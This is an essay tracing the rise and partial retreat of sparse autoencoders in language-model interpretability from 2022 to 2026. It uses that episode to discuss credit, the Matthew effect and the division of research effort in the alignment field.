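At each step, a language model holds its working state as a list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning, perhaps because superposition makes the model's features overlap. An SAE tries to undo the overlap. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes a list *x* and computes

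*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Mᵀc*.

Each row of *M* is a candidate feature, and *c* records how strongly each feature is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The second step adds the features back together in those proportions to give *x̂*, an approximation of the original list. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …).

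The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises heavy use of features. Suppose one solution has an error of 1.0 and a total feature strength of 40, while another has an error of 1.5 and a total strength of 10. If α is 0.02, the penalties total 1.8 and 1.7, so training favours the second solution, which uses its features more sparingly. Training doesn't assign meanings to features, so people or other language models infer them afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that responded to legal terms and court cases.

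### Two papers nineteen days apart

Sparse autoencoders build on an older idea called sparse coding, which describes each input as a sum of a few elements from a large set. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to a language model's activations in 2021. The boom in sparse autoencoders grew out of a September 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers showed how superposition could arise in small networks.

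Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), working at the AI safety company Conjecture, took up the problem in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They mixed a set of invented features into artificial activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. It recovered the original features, which slightly surprised them. Their results on a small language model were unclear, and they published early so that others could pick up the work. The follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, reported promising results on an extremely small model.

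In autumn 2023 two groups reported success on language models within three weeks of each other.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Authors' organisations | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Models studied | Mainly two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer model with 512 neurons |
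| Training data for the SAE | 10 to 50 million activation lists | 8 billion |
| Where it appeared | Preprint, workshop, then a peer-reviewed conference | Anthropic's website |

Cunningham and colleagues mainly compared SAE features with single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. They had GPT-4 describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, where it would be active. SAE features scored far better than the alternatives, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE offered hardly any improvement.

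Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a simpler model much more thoroughly. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, published interactive displays of 90 of the dictionaries and gave practical advice on training them. They also admitted that they had looked for a single number to show whether an SAE was working and had found none that was satisfactory.

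The Cunningham and Bricken papers come close to a case Merton wanted someone to study, in which researchers of unequal standing make the same discovery. The discoveries were not fully independent, however. Both groups were responding to Anthropic's work on superposition. Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report, and *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* records that he repeated its main experiment at Anthropic. Lee Sharkey, the first author of the Conjecture report, also co-wrote Cunningham's paper. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the Conjecture work and cited Cunningham's manuscript, so their readers could learn of the earlier work.

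Anthropic had the better publicity. It promoted the paper on its main website with a summary dated 5 October 2023 and a plainer explanation, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. Cunningham and colleagues presented a poster at a NeurIPS workshop and posted a summary on a forum.

Citation totals taken from an index in October 2026 would be a poor guide to who got more credit. Indexes often miss papers on company websites, including Anthropic's. Cunningham's paper exists in several versions, and the conference version lists the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so its citations may be split between two names.

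Reference lists give a rough alternative. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) all cite both Anthropic's group and Cunningham's. Three papers are a small sample, but they give no sign that researchers cite Anthropic's paper in place of the other. Credit is sometimes distorted in smaller ways. Korznikov and colleagues credit pioneering work to Bricken in 2023 and Huben in 2024, and a reader going by those dates would conclude that Anthropic came first. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga, credits both teams with the invention but places Cunningham's at Conjecture, which is not among the four organisations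 listed on the paper.

Anthropic may also have hired one of its rivals. *SplInterp* (2025) lists an H. Cunningham as an author of Anthropic's next big SAE paper, presumably the Hoagy Cunningham who led the 2023 work. If so, recognition for work done outside the labs gave him access to far larger models for his next experiment, as cumulative advantage would predict. But it would be just as natural for a company to hire someone who had just shown that he could do the work.

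### The rush of 2024

Researchers improved SAEs quickly. DeepMind's team introduced two designs in 2024 and released Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4. Others developed crosscoders, which look for features that several models share, and SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, and particularly to his charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. This is one observer's opinion, but it describes a mechanism like the Pólya urn. SAEs were also convenient for newcomers, and a method that a student can try in a weekend will attract students whether or not it turns out to be the best one. Korznikov and colleagues later trained SAEs with tens of thousands of features in about 12 hours each on a single graphics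 processor, and Gemma Scope provided SAEs that were already trained.

In May 2024, Anthropic published a paper applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The paper described features that responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, along with features related to safety. In a public demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model talk about the bridge constantly. Researchers outside Anthropic could not have run this experiment because they had no access to the model's activations.

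### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve, with a probability for each. One was demonstrating a useful type of task. A much harder one was finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could. When the paper came out, he judged that it had achieved only the first three. He had given each of those a probability above 50 percent and each of the other seven a probability below 50 percent.

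Casper then scored the paper against his own expectations. For each item he had given probability *p*, the paper received 1 − *p* for success and −*p* for failure. It scored −0.74, and he concluded that it had underperformed.

This score is less damning than it looks. Casper's rule subtracts the sum of his probabilities from the number of successes, so a total of −0.74 with three successes means he expected 3.74 on average. Four successes would have given +0.26, so −0.74 was one of the two possible scores closest to zero. The predictions are better evidence that Casper knew to expect vivid demonstrations from such a paper, without comparisons against other methods.

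Casper also objected more broadly to how Anthropic presented the work. He thought the paper relied on cherry-picked examples, made sweeping claims about producing interpretable features, and neglected earlier research on how such examples can mislead. Peer review might have caught these problems, but Anthropic published the paper on its own website, its staff promoted the results on social media, and the *New York Times* ran an article the same day. Casper connected such publicity to a policy memo from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed that recent advances had solved AI's black box problem. He had begun to suspect that the research was motivated more by public relations than by safety.

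Several people thought this went too far. One pointed out that Chris Olah had told the *Times* that many challenges remained, and blamed the firm for misrepresenting the research. Casper accepted that Olah's team was careful to say what remained undone, but thought some of its bolder sentences had encouraged the misunderstanding. Another reader defended the paper because it showed whether the method would work on a large model at all, an important question that outsiders could not have answered. A third asked why steering the model's behaviour did not count as a practical use. Casper replied that the team had chosen its demonstrations after seeing which features it had. He wanted researchers to list the changes to the model's behaviour in advance, then compare SAEs with the many other ways of making those changes.

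His charge about motives is hard to test, since a company can want both publicity and safety. His point about comparisons was sound, and researchers began making such comparisons in early 2025.

### Random networks and simple probes

At least five papers critical of SAEs appeared in January and February 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which casts doubt on the idea that the features are the model's own. Other papers found that SAEs did not identify a single correct set of units, or that detectors using SAE features did not transfer well to new tasks.

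In perhaps the simplest check, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters and on ordinary trained ones, then had a language model describe the features, as is standard. Measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for both, across model sizes and layers.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activity each time. An SAE might therefore find a readable feature for a word without revealing anything about what the network learned in training. Garriga-Alonso interprets the result mainly as a sign that the automated descriptions are poor. On either interpretation, a readable feature is much weaker evidence of understanding the model than many people had assumed.

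In March, DeepMind's team compared SAEs with probes, simple classifiers that computational linguists had long used. Probes take little time and compute to train, but they can detect only the concepts labelled in their training examples.

The team tested whether SAE features would help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Many people had hoped that a detector restricted to a few meaningful concepts would handle unfamiliar cases better than one that could use any quirk of the data. Ordinary probes did better, by enough that Nanda thought the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

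Nanda said this experiment alone had not changed his mind. Several other practical attempts had failed, including one to make a model forget what it knew. Known defects had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. He thought good uses would have been easier to find if the method were truly powerful.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the probe comparison showed. He argued that even if an SAE had separated a model's concepts perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The result would then be evidence against a particular theory of generalisation, or against the practical value of interpretability as a whole, but only weak evidence against SAEs. He preferred tests in which a person uses an understanding of the features to correct a model, such as by removing gender-related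 features from one that guesses people's professions. But he conceded that simply deleting certain words from the text had since performed well on that task.

Nanda answered that safety researchers need to detect harmful requests, and that SAEs had been worse at it. Both points can be true. DeepMind's experiment gave people a good reason not to use SAEs to detect things they can already label, but little evidence about other uses.

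### What the 2026 sanity checks found

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues, who work at Russian universities and institutes, tested SAEs in two ways. They began with artificial data, as Conjecture had, so that they knew the true features. Conjecture had used twice as many features as dimensions, while Korznikov's group used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is closer to how people use SAEs in practice. The group also gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

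When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK, one of four popular sparse autoencoder designs, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs each explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost no features, and one found only three. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 percent, while all four explained about 71 percent of the variation.

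With those frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent for about 99 percent. An SAE that finds mostly common features, as these did, can therefore fail to recover most features and still describe much of the activity. This may not matter for everyday purposes, but someone looking for a rare sign of deception needs the features that these SAEs missed.

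The second test used two real models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and versions with some parts fixed or restricted at random values. If the usual scores measured what an SAE had learned, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
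| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The large number of features helps in the third test. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 features, and if a feature's usefulness for detecting some concept varied purely by chance, the best one would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average.

The version that came closest to the trained SAEs was also less random than "partly random" suggests. Each of its features could move away from its random starting direction, as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. (A cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) Such a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have about 0.02, so this version could learn a good deal. Versions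 with completely fixed features did clearly worse at explaining variation (0.58) and changing facts (about 0.6), but about as well at detecting concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method. They have also designed an SAE of their own.

### Reasons for keeping them

One of Nanda's colleagues suggested thinking of SAEs as a kind of clustering, which gives a useful first impression of a mass of data but often divides it in odd places. Once someone has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably test it better. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They argue that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this difference separates the negative results from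 the positive ones. They propose using SAEs to audit AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

The distinction fits the record, since DeepMind's experiment concerned a known concept. But this explanation came after the failures, and researchers had hoped for more, including a complete catalogue of a model's concepts. Supporters could test it by hiding unusual behaviours in models and comparing how many of them people find with SAEs and with simpler methods, such as reading transcripts or questioning the model. Nanda's colleague thought it was still unclear whether SAEs would do better.

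Garriga-Alonso calls the retreat from SAEs an overcorrection. He concedes that they explain only about 80 percent of the variation in activations and never helped his own research, but considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts a model uses. Researchers can work around the unexplained variation by treating it as a separate component and checking how much it contributes to a given result. He credits this approach with enabling Anthropic's later studies of how a model carries out particular tasks.

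Work on SAEs continued in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposed a new training method in April, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* analysed features through the model's weights. David Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released a benchmark that uses more realistic artificial data. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the people working on SAEs, so it is hard to say whether the field has shrunk or only lowered its expectations. But some earlier advocates have left. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and now tries to break down a model's weights instead of its activations.

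### Did evidence bring researchers in?

The 2023 papers gave researchers good reasons to try SAEs. Cunningham's group compared SAEs with several alternatives, two groups obtained similar results with different models, and anyone could repeat the work on a small open model.

The early results were weak reasons for so many people to specialise in SAEs. They compared SAEs with other ways of breaking up activations, but not with the simplest method for a practical task. Conjecture had shown that SAEs could recover known features, but only in an easy case. A prominent test on random networks took about sixteen months to appear, although the small models and the code were available from the start. Without a good measure of success, researchers judged SAEs largely by whether the features looked meaningful, and the test on random networks later showed that this could establish little.

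The groups that took up SAEs also did not decide independently. Nanda had worked at Anthropic before he joined DeepMind, Sharkey linked Conjecture to Cunningham's paper, and many of the newcomers came through fellowship programmes. Much of the apparently strong agreement among three large labs working on the same method traced back to a few people and one paper on superposition.

The enthusiasm was not necessarily foolish. A new tool often attracts people before anyone knows its limits, and some of the later criticism depended on tools that enthusiasts had built. An Anthropic paper published anonymously might also have attracted wide attention, since it offered detailed results and instructions. We cannot tell from the history alone how much of the attention was due to the company's name and how much to its work.

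### Did evidence drive them out?

The case against SAEs had better support than the case for them had in 2023. It included comparisons with simple methods and tests on random networks, and Heap's and Korznikov's groups shared no authors with DeepMind's. DeepMind's announcement also deserves weight because, like the testimony of Merton's laureates, it went against the speakers' interests. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and had little to gain from admitting that they were disappointing.

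The retreat may still have followed a prominent lab more than the accumulating evidence. Garriga-Alonso thought the turning point was DeepMind's announcement, although the five critical papers had already come out. He also describes people telling him that SAEs don't work and implying that he should study something else. That claim goes further than DeepMind's result, which concerned one kind of use, or Korznikov's, which mainly discredited the scores, so some of the people repeating it have probably not examined the findings.

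On the other hand, DeepMind published its reasons along with its decision, so readers did not have to guess what the team had found, as people do in a cascade. Its announcement also collected several failures that outsiders had not seen. A researcher who gave up SAEs in April 2025 might have deferred to a famous team, or might have learned something new from it. Anthropic's researchers continued to develop closely related methods, so they evidently did not feel bound to follow DeepMind.

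Only about two months passed between the first of the five papers and DeepMind's announcement, which is too little time to separate these explanations. Nanda also co-authored two of the five, so the negative results came partly from an established researcher. Garriga-Alonso's account is only one person's, and he is defending a method he works on. Counting new SAE projects month by month would show whether researchers began to leave before March 2025, though papers from projects already under way would keep appearing for months. Interviews with those who left could establish which results they had read, and whether they had changed their minds about SAEs or only about how a paper on them would be received.

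## Does unequal attention help or harm a young field?

The many researchers who took up sparse autoencoders had less time for other methods, but they also built shared tools and exposed the method's limits within a few years. Concentrated attention can therefore help a field even when it is unfair to the people who miss out. Philosophers of science have argued both that it helps and that it harms, mostly using simplified mathematical models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have fitted these models to alignment research, so how well they apply depends on which of their assumptions hold there.

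### How fame could earn its extra credit

Merton thought that a famous name helped findings circulate, but he still regarded the extra credit as unjust. Strevens (2006) defends the extra credit in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*. Scientists often have to decide whether to rely on a finding before anyone has checked it, and at that stage a finding is more credible if its author has a record of success. The name therefore makes the paper more useful, because colleagues can build on the result sooner and with less risk. If credit should match what a contribution is worth to science, the eminent author has earned more of it.

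Suppose 80 percent of one author's findings hold up, and 50 percent of another's. A researcher gains 10 points by building on a sound finding and loses 5 by building on a false one. Before anyone checks, a finding by the more reliable author is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points on average, and one by the other author is worth 2.5, so some difference in credit looks fair.

For this to work, reputation has to track reliability, and readers have to trust a name no more than its owner's record warrants. Many of the reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name on a manuscript seem to have trusted it much more than that. The advantage should also fade, because once other researchers have confirmed both findings, each is worth 10 points, whoever made it. The argument can therefore justify extra credit at first, but not an advantage that keeps growing.

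### Competent or lucky?

Strevens considered it obvious that a scientist's past success makes their next finding more credible. Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, doubts this because the past success may have been luck.

His model starts with how academics choose what to read. They have limited time, so they prefer one paper to another if it is at least as good on every criterion they care about and better on at least one. In a large community, with papers at every combination of scores, small differences in quality then produce very large differences in readership. If *k* is the number of criteria and *R*(*n*) is the average number of readers of a paper that scores *n* on all of them, then

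*R*(*n*) ≥ 2^((*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)) × *R*(1).

With two criteria, a paper that scores 5 on both gets at least 16 times as many readers as one that scores 1 on both. With three criteria, the ratio is at least 256.

Very unequal attention can therefore arise without any bias towards famous names. Heesen warns against regressions that assume citations rise in proportion to quality, since they could make a steeper rise look like favouritism. Liang and colleagues' comparison of industry and academic papers is less exposed to this problem, because taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line.

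But the papers could differ in quality because their authors differ in ability or luck. Suppose 20 of a field's 1,000 researchers are good and succeed in 80 percent of their projects, while the other 980 are average and succeed in 60 percent. After five projects each, about 7 good researchers and 76 average ones will have perfect records, so only 8 percent of those with perfect records are good. Heesen proves that if good scientists are rare enough, this share can be as small as one likes.

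Longer records are more informative. A researcher with ten successes out of ten has a 27 percent chance of being good, and one with twenty out of twenty has an 87 percent chance. Few people in a field as young as alignment have finished twenty projects of their own. The calculation also assumes that each project's outcome is independent of the others. If early success brings better collaborators and more computing power, later successes are weaker evidence of ability.

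Heesen concludes that nobody can establish whether most superstars are competent or lucky, because the only way to measure the quality of their next papers is to ask other academics, whose opinions their fame has already affected. This seems too strong. Judges can assess a paper without knowing who wrote it, and researchers can use chance events to measure how long the effects of luck last. The Dutch grant study used applicants close to the funding line for this purpose, and *Searching for Superstars* uses the weather during astronomers' telescope sessions. Such methods can estimate how much luck matters across a group, but not which individuals were lucky.

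Steep rewards may also favour people who cut corners. *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* (2024) models academic careers with bottlenecks, moments when a few people advance and the rest drop out. Questionable practices can spread through such bottlenecks even if they bring no benefit on average, and the most successful academics in the model are the most likely to have gained from fraud. A fellowship of a few months that may lead to a job offer is such a bottleneck, although nobody has shown that fellows behave worse because of it.

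### Why a field gains from dividing its effort

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on the less promising approach. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem, and approach A has a 70 percent chance of being workable, while B has a 30 percent chance. If an approach is workable, each researcher on it has an even chance of making it succeed. The chance that at least one approach succeeds depends on how they divide:

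| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 74.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 77.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 77.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 66.7% |

Suppose ten researchers are choosing between two approaches, and approach A is more likely to work. If they all choose on that basis, they will all choose A. But the tenth person on A adds almost nothing, because the other nine would nearly always have found whatever there was to find.

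Competition for credit can fix this. Suppose the first person to make an approach succeed gets the credit, and everyone working on it is equally likely to be that person. With ten people on A, each has a 7 percent chance of the credit, so one of them would do better to move to B, where working alone gives a 15 percent chance. People keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which is almost the best division. According to the lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher therefore thought that fame-seeking scientists might do better as a group than pure truth-seekers. Strevens later argued that the priority rule, under which only the first discoverer gets the credit, divides scientists efficiently in this way.

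The mechanism works only if the credit reaches the person who earned it. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that no central authority hands out prestige. Scientists credit whomever they believe came first, and they learn about discoveries through the people they know. A famous model of how neighbourhoods become segregated is named after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal. Schelling then wrote a book that brought his ideas to a much wider audience. In Rubin and Schneider's model, prestige can accumulate among well-connected scientists even if nobody is biased and everyone is equally skilled, and this can push researchers away from the best division of labour.

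If any of the ten researchers who succeeds with B can expect only half the credit due, because few colleagues will hear about it, only one will choose B. The chance of a solution then falls from 77.5 to 74.4 percent, so the unknown researcher's loss of credit harms everyone.

### When one bad result reaches everybody

A group can also abandon a good approach because its members share their results too widely. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with simulations in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later repeated the simulations under many more conditions.

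In the simpler version, one can picture doctors who know that an old drug works half the time. A new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time, and the truth is 50.1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. Doctors then see their own results and those of their contacts, and revise their opinions by Bayes's rule. If the new drug succeeds *s* times in *t* trials, each doctor who sees the results calculates

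new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(2*s* − *t*).

Suppose five doctors try the new drug on 5,000 patients and it helps 2,450 of them, a little short of the expected 2,505. The odds that the new drug is better drop by a third, so any doctor who sees all the results and was less than 60 percent confident in it beforehand goes back to the old drug. If all five do, nobody is testing the new drug any more, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. Had each doctor seen only a few of the results, some would probably have seen better figures and kept using the new drug.

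Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with rings, in which each member saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often. He also tried a wheel, in which a central member communicates with everyone and the others mainly with their neighbours. The wheel, the most unequal of the three, did worse than the ring but better than full sharing. The main problem in the model was therefore that the same unlucky results reached everyone at once, rather than that attention was unequal. A perfectly equal field whose members all read everything could have the same problem.

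Zollman's historical example was the peptic ulcer. Bacteria cause most ulcers, and researchers had suspected this since the nineteenth century. On the usual account, they dropped the idea for decades after a large 1954 study by the prominent gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines this account by analysing the text of the medical literature, and argues that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

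Less communication substantially improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues ran each combination of settings at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between drugs, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, compared with 20 for full sharing.

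Other changes reverse the result. In a related model, fully connected groups did better when members sometimes tried the option they thought worse, and also when some participants were trying to sway the group towards a fixed conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues do cite some support from an experiment with people, in which less connected groups seemed to do better at harder searches. Using a different model, *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) similarly found that varied ways of learning helped only when problems were hard enough.

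A community should still keep more than one approach going for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements improve a group's answers by doing this, including sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their minds. Hiding good data can also do this, but it deprives researchers of useful evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer stubborn or exploratory researchers and stricter standards for how much evidence it takes to settle a question.

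### Which assumptions hold in alignment?

Zollman's conditions fit some alignment research better than others. Only a few groups can train or inspect the most capable models, and each large experiment is expensive, so few researchers study those models and there is little data on them. If the competing methods are also close in merit, one disappointing result could end work on a good idea. But thousands of people can run experiments on small open models, so spreading those results widely should do more good than harm.

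The assumption that the evidence measures the right thing is harder to defend. The doctors in Zollman's model can see whether their patients recover, but alignment researchers may wait years for equivalent evidence. Until then they rely on substitutes, such as the standard scores for sparse autoencoders. If every group uses the same poor substitute, isolating the groups from one another won't help, though groups that use different tests might catch the problem.

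The same delay weakens Kitcher's reason for optimism. In his model, researchers move to the neglected approach because they expect credit if it succeeds. If nobody can tell for years whether it has succeeded, the credit goes to whatever impresses colleagues now, and an unpopular approach has fewer colleagues to impress. It may also offer no mentor and no job. Some division of labour exists anyway, since ethics and bias work accounts for a larger share of universities' safety citations than of the labs', but that reflects different interests more than attempts at neglected solutions to the same problem.

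Strevens's defence of the Matthew effect is more tempting in alignment but also less secure. Readers who can't check a result have more reason to rely on its author's name, but because results are hard to check, few authors have a record of properly tested work. The defence is strongest for experimental work with released code, where researchers can earn a reputation for careful experiments, and weakest for predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

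As a field grows, it becomes harder to avoid relying on well-known names. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that without stars to settle which ideas are acceptable, scientists would go off in hundreds of directions. Heesen replies that communities of up to a hundred or so people seem able to learn whom to trust without stars, though combining the findings of many such communities would be harder. The alignment field may once have been that small, but MATS alone has now trained several times that many people.

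### Remedies and their costs

Hiding authors' names from reviewers reduces the influence of reputation on their judgments. The fall in prestigious authors' scores at ICLR is evidence that blind review changes scores, but not that it led the conference to accept better papers. If Strevens is right, blind reviewers lose useful information. They can also often guess who wrote a paper, particularly when it studies a model that only one lab can access. Blind review does not apply to preprints, forum posts or company announcements. Organisers could keep some of the benefits of both systems by asking reviewers for a score before revealing the names, then letting them revise it and explain why.

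Paying for replication addresses the problem more directly, because it gives readers better evidence than a name. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' simulations, even one independent public result helped. The priority rule discourages researchers from doing this work unpaid, since the credit has already gone to someone else. Yet replication can save the field time. If 100 researchers are each about to spend a year on a method, a replication that takes two person-years saves more time than it uses, on average, if it has more than a 2 percent chance of sparing them all a wasted year.

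Replicators may, however, choose famous results and so give them more attention. They may also lack access to the original model, and repeating an experiment exactly won't reveal that its measure of success was poor. The LessWrong Review takes less work than replication, but it reassesses only posts that members remember.

Conferences and funders could instead require every new method to be compared with simple alternatives. The sparse autoencoder episode is the best evidence that such comparisons are useful, but no experiment has tested whether formally requiring them improves a field. New methods often lose at first, and a strict rule might lead people to abandon them before anyone has improved them, as in Arthur's example of the method that becomes better only with use. Requiring authors to report the comparison, but not to win it, would mostly avoid this. Thorough comparisons also take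 computing power, which lab researchers have and independent ones often don't, so a funder that requires them should pay for them. Conceptual work may have no obvious baseline at all.

Grants for unpopular approaches come closest to what Kitcher's argument recommends, and they would support the stubborn researchers that Rosenstock and colleagues favour. But the Dutch grants advanced the winners' careers without increasing their publications or citations, so money may keep people in a field without improving their work. Money can also change what researchers call their work, as when computational linguists adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability".

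The main objection is that most unpopular approaches are unpopular for good reasons, so spreading attention evenly would mean funding weaker work. Suppose the ten researchers in Kitcher's problem can choose between approach A, with its 70 percent chance of being workable, and nine long shots with a 5 percent chance each. Putting one researcher on each approach gives only a 48 percent chance of a solution, compared with 70 percent if everyone works on A. Putting six on A and one on each of four long shots gives a 72 percent chance.

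This calculation assumes the funder knows each approach's odds of success, which nobody knows in alignment. An approach might seem unlikely to succeed only because few people have worked on it. Funders will probably ask experienced researchers for advice, and if they ask the few well-known people who shaped the popular programmes, the grants may go to whatever those people already find interesting.
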